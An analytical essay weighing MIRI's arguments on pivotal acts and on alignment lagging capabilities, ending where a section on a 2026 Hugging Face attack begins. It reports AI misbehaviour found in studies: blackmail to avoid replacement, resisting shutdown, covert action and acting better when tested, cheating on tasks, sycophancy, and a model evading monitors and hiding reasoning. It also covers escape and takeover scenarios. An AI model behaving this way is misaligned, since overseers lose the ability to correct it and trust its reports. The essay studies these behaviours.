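Yudkowsky also considered persuasion in 2022, with some scorn. He imagined someone using GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and said this would be cool but wouldn't stop anyone. An AI that could talk any government into anything would be strong enough, but it would be one of the AIs he calls dangerous, because it could treat people as machinery.

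An AI can also change minds by serving as evidence of the risk. Christiano lists a convincing demonstration of the risk among the things that could reduce it. A member of Google DeepMind's alignment team made a similar point about research into how AI systems work internally, saying that conclusive evidence that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate. The prototype could be passively safe, and people couldn't get that evidence without building it. If governments responded by closing every dangerous project, a weak AI would have helped to end the danger.

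This comes closest to a counterexample. Yudkowsky could reply that the governments did the stopping, and that they could have done it without the demonstration. That is true, but if he applies the third condition that strictly, it excludes anything that works by changing what people choose to do. An AI that raised the chance of an effective treaty from 5% to 40% would be very valuable but still wouldn't qualify.

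### Many modest contributions

Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to the search for a single decisive act. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and using up what he calls "free energy", the resources an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if ordinary AIs have already found and repaired most of the world's insecure computers, an escaped AI has fewer to take over and must be more capable to win. So modest help can raise how capable an AI must be to be lethal, and also reduce the power people need to stop it.

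He also thinks Yudkowsky misjudges how AI will carry out large projects. He expects that developers will probably train systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large collaborations that include many humans at first and fewer later. Nobody would then need a single system that goes straight from safe exercises to nanotechnology. Even if the collaboration as a whole is then the dangerous system, as Yudkowsky might answer, people inside it would at least see the intermediate work.

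Suppose six developers each have an independent 20% chance of building an AI that kills everyone. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Modest measures that stop five of the six raise it to 80%. If each developer instead has a 95% chance of killing everyone, stopping five raises humanity's chance of survival from almost zero to only 5%. Insisting on stopping every rival therefore makes sense only if any developer who continues will almost certainly build an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky believes this because of the other two claims, so the weak-system claim doesn't independently support his pessimism.

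Critch's objection is different, because he accepts that there are no weak pivotal acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he quotes Yudkowsky's argument for this, calls it correct, and concludes from it that no single institution should attempt a pivotal act. His earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticises people who want a team with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. A lab with such a plan would frighten its competitors into racing to build AGI first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would leave with a thumb drive and use an AI against the company.

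One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that Critch hadn't shown these difficulties to be worse than the difficulties of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that people would have to plan the act first, and that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out.

He would rather see a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies bring about the same outcome piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Different institutions could design the devices and install them in different countries.

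Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. This is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't show that the job needs a dangerous AI, because frightened governments can take frightening measures without one.

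Another defender of pivotal acts, replying to Critch, was willing to consider processes and objected only to ruling out acts. He wrote that people should obviously choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. But he thought most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out a pivotal act, which he compared to a very specific key for a very specific lock. He argued that requiring extra steps of careful projects might prevent them from causing harm and still leave the world worse off, as when American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic. His opponent in that discussion put the chance that a pivotal act is the solution at roughly 2% to 5%, and complained that the idea steers people away from small shifts that add up, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to start taking safety seriously.

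*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It proposes replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which leaves open what the defence would look like. The proposal still requires people to build an aligned AI capable enough to take part in that defence. Someone can therefore reject the need for a single decisive act and still think that safety requires a powerful AI.

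### How DeepMind's alignment team rated the argument

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team also rated each item on the 2022 list, speaking for themselves and not for the company. Many of them explained their ratings in comments, and the table counts only the ratings that came with comments, between two and five for each item.

| Item | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
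|---|---|---|---|
| 3: alignment must work on the first critical try | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: people can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5: a very weak system isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: a pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7: there are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9: a pivotal act needs a dangerously capable AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11: cheap, safe training isn't enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
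| 30: people can't check a plan that could save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |

None of the commenters rejected the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, though two called the item misleading, and a third said it would be a truism if "dangerous" just meant that failure implies extinction. In the whole team's ratings, the need for a pivotal act was among the items with the most disagreement, and items 4, 5, 7, 9 and 30 were among the most controversial.

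All three people who agreed with item 7 attached a condition. One agreed if a pivotal act means a discrete, powerful action that changes the whole situation, another if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and the third with caveats about cooperation. They accepted that the conclusion follows from Yudkowsky's premises but doubted the premises. The team wrote in its summary that somebody does need to end the period of acute risk, but not necessarily through one unilateral action by a few people. One member thought humans could end that period without an AGI, and another wrote that most of the world would support not building the dangerous systems at all.

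Eight people at one AI company are a small sample, and they have an obvious interest in believing that their employer's project can go well. Their ratings are more useful for locating the disagreement than for settling it. They named two of the cruxes themselves: how powerful a plan must be to save the world, and whether global cooperation is so hard that only powerful new technology could bring it about.

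### From a pivotal act to an international ban

MIRI has since changed its position on cooperation. In item 4 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just "decide not to build AGI". If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, this would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI called for international controls strong enough to halt dangerous AI development, and the 2025 book also calls for a halt.

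Soares described a version of this in an interview that Exame published in September 2026. Training a frontier AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to treat those chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He said an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough to stop any company or other country from reaching superintelligence by itself. The magazine describes the book as the point where he gave up on the technical route. He compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work.

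MIRI still holds the weak-system claim while calling for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky argued from two premises that a pivotal act was necessary: no weak AI can stop the rivals, and people won't stop them by agreement. MIRI has kept the first premise but is now more willing to act on the chance that the second is wrong. In Lakatos's terms, the pivotal act belonged to the protective belt, the part of a theory that can be revised without giving up its core. Yudkowsky's 2022 list already included the exception for a worldwide halt, so it would be unfair to say that MIRI invented it later to rescue the argument.

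MIRI's turn to a worldwide halt substantially changed its strategy. In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned a halt in half a sentence and then defined success in alignment as getting an AI to perform a pivotal act. Someone who followed him then would have tried to align a very powerful AI on behalf of a small group, whereas someone who follows MIRI now would lobby governments. Christiano had recommended something close to the current approach in his 2022 reply. He argued that only extreme confidence about politics could justify preferring overwhelming force to ordinary policy influence, and that states would see a lab with that much power as a threat to their existence. He thought a policy of restricting powerful computers would be unusual in history but still much more likely than humanity's survival was by Yudkowsky's overall estimate.

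MIRI's stated reasons were greater pessimism about alignment and relatively more hope about governments. Only the hope about governments counts against the 2022 forecast, since an unlikely option can become the best one merely because the alternatives got worse. Soares gave Exame some evidence for hope, citing American export controls on Anthropic's models, Xi Jinping's remarks about not losing control of the technology, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. He added that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis. These are reasons to think that people can stop AI development, but they don't address what a weak AI could do.

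Soares's agreement also falls short of the halt in item 4, because it covers chips but not algorithms, and only two countries rather than the whole Earth. Suppose a lethal AI takes 100,000 chips to train today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about a hundred, too few for inspectors to track. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy pointed out that algorithms were improving at least as fast as training runs were growing, and that researchers mostly develop them in small test runs, which a limit on large runs wouldn't affect. The controls in that strategy are meant to halt any dangerous AI development. To do that, they would have to cover research on algorithms too. On Yudkowsky's reasoning in item 4, an agreement about chips alone would only postpone the deadline.

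The questions Yudkowsky put to Critch also apply to a ban. He has answered at least the one about violence. In Time magazine in March 2023, he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That answer is specific enough for people to judge. It is also evidence that a ban, though very difficult politically, doesn't need a superhuman AI, because air forces already have the bombs.

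### Enhancing human intelligence

Another reader of the 2024 strategy asked what the extra time would be for. He wrote that unless MIRI named the process it wanted to finish before superintelligence arrived, nobody could tell whether it was better to slow AI down or speed that process up.

One possible answer is to make people cleverer, which MIRI mentioned as an alternative in its January 2024 update. In the terms of the 2022 preamble, cleverer researchers might work out more of the textbook from the future without the failed attempts. They would still face a first critical try, but with a better chance of getting it right. This wouldn't be a counterexample to the weak-system claim, because no AI would be doing the work. It also has risks, since cleverer people could build AI faster too, and they might not all want to wait.

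The defender of pivotal acts who replied to Critch had suggested a version that uses AI. An AGI would help people copy human brains into software, and thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would then watch AI projects around the world and intervene before anyone did something dangerous. He liked this because it would be less destructive than melting GPUs. But the plan requires an AGI that can do extraordinary neuroscience, and somebody would have to align that AGI first.

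Biological enhancement avoids the problem, but it may be slow. If it meant choosing or editing the genes of embryos, the halt would have to last until the children had grown up and learned the field, which would take at least twenty years. At the rate in the example above, the number of chips needed would have fallen from 100,000 to less than one by then, so governments would have to hold back research on algorithms for a generation.

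## Whether alignment lags behind capabilities: the argument and the experiments

A halt that long would be unnecessary if people were on course to align AI before anyone built a lethal system. MIRI claims they aren't. This lag claim has two parts: AI systems' abilities carry over to new conditions further than their alignment does, and alignment researchers aren't making real progress.

Either claim could be true without the other. If good behaviour carried over to new conditions by itself, a stagnant research field would do little harm. If it didn't, researchers might still find a way to make it do so. Soares relies on both claims in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. He wrote that aligning AI is a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, much like others people have solved. He was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on what he considered the hard part,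 the failure of alignment to carry over.

### Why training corrects beliefs but not goals

In item 21 of the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" when an AI has a wrong belief but not when it has a wrong goal. Suppose a company trains an AI to serve its customers and rewards it when they leave good ratings. If the AI believes that parcels take two days when they take five, customers complain, the reward falls, and training corrects the belief. But an AI that wants high ratings behaves the same way as one that wants happy customers, and earns the same reward, as long as only happy customers leave high ratings. Training therefore doesn't correct its goal. The two AIs behave differently once they can write the ratings themselves, and by then the one that wants high ratings is just as good at predicting delivery times as the other.

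In item 22 he adds that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why the same human brain could learn to hunt and to land on the Moon. Training that pushes hard enough for ability will probably find this core. He thinks alignment has no such core, or at least none that training would easily find. Soares describes the same idea as a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training push an AI towards competence because they teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning effectively. But competence doesn't determine an AI's goals, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want.

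Soares calls the moment when an AI slides into the well a "sharp left turn", meaning that the AI starts to work so well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, that it threatens the world more or less singlehandedly. The AI needn't rewrite itself to do this, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains. He imagines a company called OpenMind that has trained its AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, accept being switched off, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI applies what it learned about not fooling itself to the new fields, but it no longer accepts being switched off.

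The difference between beliefs and goals is real, but it shows only that training won't automatically repair a wrong goal, not that the goal will be wrong to begin with. If an AI did come to want what its developers want, greater ability would not by itself give it a reason to want something else. Soares therefore needs the further premise that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it survives, so a more capable AI has more reason to get around whatever makes it accept being switched off. This is a good reason to expect trouble with shutdown and with limits on what an AI may do, because those interfere with its other aims. It is a weaker reason to expect an AI to lose a real concern for people, since an AI with that concern would want to keep it.

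### The analogy with human evolution

MIRI's main evidence that goals do go wrong is human evolution, which Yudkowsky also used as an example of sudden gains in ability. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes a creature and its relatives pass on. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. When people became clever enough to understand fitness, they didn't start pursuing it. They use contraception, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Their abilities carried over to conditions their ancestors never met, but their "alignment" with natural selection did not.

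Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks both halves of this story have explanations that don't apply to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts with the jump in ability. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of it is lost when the animal dies, because only genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in ten thousand of what each generation learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. On this account, humans leapt ahead because nearly all learning had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

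Pope explains the change in goals in a similar way. Each human brain learns afresh from the rewards and experiences of its own surroundings, so an ancient human and a modern one are like two separate training runs, rather than one person trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. The differences between them aren't evidence of how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a related objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts all of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to improve its score. Evolution can only change the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing of what the brain learns during life. They conclude that gradient descent is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Someone who grows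 up where everybody condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

That example is less comforting than they intend. The medieval Church taught that lending at interest was a sin. Italian bankers who accepted this teaching earned their interest through currency exchange contracts, which didn't count as loans. They followed the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Upbringing predicts people's values much better than evolution does, but it still allows the kind of failure that worries MIRI.

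Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in item 15, where he predicted that people would point out that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than evolution. He replied that they would be relying on cases where optimisation had not produced a general intelligence and neglecting the only case where it had. The blog post *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that being able to explain one episode is a poor reason for never citing evolution again, and that such a rule would exclude most arguments from past cases.

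Pope goes too far when he says that evolution provides no evidence at all. It proves that a process that selects for one thing can produce a capable creature that wants another, and without the human example we couldn't have been sure of that. But Pope's explanation should make us much less confident that the same thing will happen again, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address it. The reply is also out of date. In 2022 Yudkowsky could reasonably say that humans were the only general intelligence anyone had seen an optimising process produce. Gradient descent has since produced systems that write software, prove theorems and run experiments. They may not have reached the level he had in mind, but they are much closer than early humans to what MIRI is trying to predict, and we can study them directly.

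In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested that animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. Breeders choose what they select for and can look at the results before they continue. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably stay that way across the whole present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond that.

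A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, answered this in 2025 with an analogy to tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so orange fur hides a tiger well enough, even though humans find it conspicuous. Selection didn't act on a colour difference that the prey couldn't see, and he argued that developers likewise shape only the parts of an AI's behaviour that they know how to check. He added that dog breeders start with an animal whose nature is mostly settled, and have still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

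His opponent in that discussion, who also thinks AI might well kill everyone, replied that training is far more precise than breeding. Developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, and nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple patterns that fit the examples, so MIRI has to explain why the *simple* pattern would be bad, not just that countless bad patterns would fit too. This improves the argument by replacing a general expectation of strangeness with a question about what developers include in the training data and what they leave out.

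Pope expects alignment to carry over even if AIs speed up AI research. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected no advance to badly disrupt any method. The record so far mostly supports him, but all of those advances were moderate steps by human researchers. Soares is talking about a step large enough to take an AI from helping with physics to mastering it.

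### Six examples of "alien drives"

If alignment doesn't carry over well, AIs should already behave badly in unusual situations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do. In the online supplement to their book, a page called *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* gives six examples:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
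2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a human rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
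6. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that these AIs have strange drives that lead to helpful behavior in ordinary conditions but not in others. They put most weight on the last example. When asked, ChatGPT correctly says that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but hours into a conversation with such a person, it may feed them anyway. So an AI can know what its makers would want and still not do it.

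Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also say that such behaviour is rare, and that if AIs resemble humans morally, anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs.

They are right that the list doesn't show anything alien, but MIRI's argument only requires that the drives differ from what the developers intended, as these plainly did. An AI that blackmails people for human-sounding reasons is still misaligned. Moral resemblance to humans also doesn't offer much reassurance about an AI that could overpower everybody, since few people would hand that power to a randomly chosen human.

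The more serious weakness is how Yudkowsky and Soares chose their examples. They picked six episodes from an enormous number of conversations, which shows that failures happen but not how often, or whether they become more or less common as models improve. Some of the failures were also temporary. Anthropic reported that the released version of Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly like other companies' models, though it still took extreme actions more often than Anthropic's earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call chatbots noisy evidence because developers repeatedly train them to sound friendly. That gives them some reason to put more weight on bad behaviour than on good, since the bad behaviour appeared despite the training. But the bad behaviour doesn't show whether the AI was pursuing a goal or imitating a character from its training text.

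### Tests for blackmail, resistance to shutdown and scheming

Experiments can give better evidence than anecdotes because researchers can repeat a situation and change one thing at a time. In Anthropic's best-known experiment, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. According to the report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

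The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the cases it judged real and in 6.5% of those it judged a test, a result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. This is a small-scale version of what Yudkowsky predicts, that a model's behaviour will change when it thinks the stakes are real. But the belief may not have caused the difference, because Claude sorted the cases itself, and those it judged real may have differed in other ways that also made blackmail more likely.

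One of the researchers stressed that the scenario was unnatural, since it removed every compromise the model might have chosen. He and his colleagues were searching for bad behaviour, not estimating how common it is. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since added four kinds of failure in newer models working as agents: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. So the problem didn't go away with one generation of models, though the new examples don't show how common it is either.

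Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen leading models would let someone switch them off. The models solved maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned them that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

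The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), doesn't think this supports fears of catastrophe. He observes that continuing the task would have harmed nobody, that this was one study of one task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from a single model. He also cites Google DeepMind researchers who eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Telling the models why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

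Thorstad is probably right. An AI that stops resisting once somebody explains the request clearly was more likely confused about its instructions than trying to survive. The result is still awkward for optimists, because the behaviour of the most capable models depended heavily on wording. But Yudkowsky can't use the experiment as evidence for the survival motive he fears, which is also the motive Soares's shutdown argument is about.

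In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*. They trained models to read and reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding relevant information, then tested them in 26 kinds of situation outside that training. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after. This counts against the claim, at least for AI systems at o3's level, because the training carried over to unfamiliar situations.

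But models sometimes reason in writing about whether they are being tested, and they act covertly less often when they think a test is under way. In one experimental training run, the rate of such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yudkowsky warned in item 31 that people can't rely on an AI's behaviour to learn what the AI has a reason to hide.

Models' stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the fall in misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%, a reduction of about 97%. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it mentions that it is in a test, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. If it mentions this in 20.6% of cases instead of 2%, its measured misbehaviour falls by only about a fifth. Models may also notice tests without writing it down, and the experiments can't rule that out.

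### Better scores and less readable reasoning

OpenAI reported gains in both capabilities and alignment for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It was also less likely to take destructive actions in realistic office settings. So a large gain in capabilities came with a gain in alignment, as far as OpenAI could measure it. If the claim about AI systems applied at this level of capability, we would expect the opposite, but Soares doesn't think it does. In 2022 he predicted that AIs would score better and better on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security.

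The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to get past the company's monitors, it sometimes did. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to try, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text.

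These results make the good ones harder to interpret. If monitors caught 80% of one model's serious misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. These percentages are invented, and many bad actions are visible whatever the model writes about them, so the improvement may well be real. But people can't be sure how much behaviour has improved if monitoring gets worse at the same time. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

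This matters more for the claim about research, because it suggests that researchers can lose tools as well as gain them. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow an AI's reasoning at all. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Companies choose such designs for efficiency, so progress in capabilities can set alignment research back even when nobody intends it.

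### Whether the research field is making progress

In the last part of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that AI companies take less care to find flaws in their plans than engineers take over an ordinary bridge. He thinks people choose alignment problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish, and get funding. He writes that the field "is not making real progress" and couldn't recognise progress if it occurred, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In a follow-up post that year, Soares explained why he thought a number of research proposals neglected the sharp left turn, though he found some of them promising.

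Pope took nearly the opposite view. In an October 2023 debate published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, he told Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He thought the main solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Shapira compared him to someone surveying the Earth a million years ago who sees fish that swim and beavers that build dams, and can't imagine that one species will go to the Moon. The analogy is a reason to expect surprising abilities from AI, but it doesn't show that AI's aims will also surprise us, which was the point in dispute.

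The experiments above suggest that Pope was too quick to declare success, since human feedback didn't prevent the blackmail or the cheating. A large experiment from August 2026 is a better test of Yudkowsky's verdict. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents as alignment researchers on ten failures for which tests already existed, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested them on a small model from another developer. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

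The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had closed. For one test, this is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the distance to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

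The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

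Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for their best ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did.

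That unfairness makes the human results relevant to the one-shot argument, because the researchers had to propose a method for a familiar problem and get it right without a second attempt. On three of the seven failures, none of their ideas both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. The scoring was strict and the sample was small, with only about four ideas per failure, but the result fits Yudkowsky's view that people solve such problems by trying repeatedly and would do much worse if they couldn't.

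But the experiment mostly counts against his verdict on the field. He said that researchers couldn't recognise progress, but here they defined it beforehand, hid part of the test and found that the gains held. The experiment also bears on the weak-system claim, because the agents did useful alignment work without being able to threaten anybody. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, but none of the methods they report came from cheating.

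MIRI could answer, on Yudkowsky's reasoning in items 13 and 14, that these were the wrong problems. All ten failures appear in weak models, and researchers already knew how to test for them, whereas he expects the lethal ones to appear later. Chen and colleagues concede much of this, writing that some failures have no tests yet because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and that without a test the agents have no target.

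Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had already argued, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), that such problems would make automated research misleading. They distinguish tasks with a clear measure of success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where people make systematic errors of judgement. Deciding whether an advanced AI is safe is the second kind of task, because developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it proves. If developers train AIs that do research to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that humans don't notice.

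Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence from different safety tests. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 20%, so a safety assessment that treats them as independent would be wrong by a factor of several hundred, even if nobody lied. Copies of one AI share their training and blind spots, so they are more likely than a group of human researchers to share such an assumption.

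They compare alignment with physics, where most nineteenth-century scientists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, and nobody died because of the mistake. The comparison applies Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals to the people doing the research. A company that is wrong about how to make an AI cleverer finds out when the AI fails at its tasks, but one that is wrong about how to make an AI safe may not find out until the AI is dangerous.

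Yudkowsky was wrong to say that the field couldn't recognise progress, at least where failures are visible and harmless. He still has a strong case about problems that nobody can observe safely, and that case doesn't depend on researchers being careless or choosing easy topics to get funding.

### Why nobody knows the size of the lag

People can measure how fast capabilities are growing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its test tasks were too short to measure longer times reliably. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities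 index, which Chen and colleagues used to report that Claude Opus 4.8, at 158, was slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, at 156.

Alignment has no such common scale. Chen and colleagues measure the share of a gap that a method closed on particular tests, OpenAI counts flags, and Apollo Research counts covert actions. No one can convert these measures into one another, so no one can plot alignment beside capabilities and measure the distance between them. MIRI's claim that alignment is *far* behind is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement, as is any claim that it is keeping up.

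Even a good scale for misbehaviour wouldn't show whether alignment is keeping up with capabilities, because the amount of alignment people need grows with what AI can do. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but companies give it ten times as many tasks, they will see five times as many incidents. If the model can also do more damage each time, the risk grows further, even though the model is better aligned by any ordinary measure.

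The most direct test of the claim about AI systems would be to apply one alignment method to a series of increasingly capable models and see whether it works less well as they improve. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale when they applied their methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked. A long series of such results would make it harder to believe that alignment generally weakens as capabilities grow. But it couldn't rule out a sharp left turn at a level of capability nobody has reached, because all the models tested would belong to the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call Before.

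Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. They think that harder failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days, in which case researchers will have to wait days for each result and can try far fewer ideas. Capabilities researchers have to run long tasks too, but they can usually see at the end whether the program works.

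## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about failures that can be survived

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence about misaligned AIs came from laboratory tests and from chatbots that lied or flattered. Then AI agents broke into real companies' computers without being told to, and people recovered. In the autumn of 2025, Barak and Kokotajlo had each said what they expected to see before any fatal failure, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

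### What Barak and Kokotajlo expected

Barak expected AI failures to happen in public and get worse with each generation, with the harm growing exponentially, much as AIs' abilities have. He thought developers who missed a problem in the laboratory would encounter it in the real world. He also allowed that people might explain the failures away and end in catastrophe anyway.

Kokotajlo, who isn't at MIRI, had named a more specific event that he didn't expect, in which an AI takes over its maker's datacentre, misbehaves further and gets caught. Only repeated cases would have persuaded him that people had several chances to learn. He asked Barak for examples of failures that people would survive, but that would be similar enough to the first unrecoverable failure that studying them would let people prevent it. Barak replied by discussing the pace of progress and gave no examples.

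### The attack on Hugging Face

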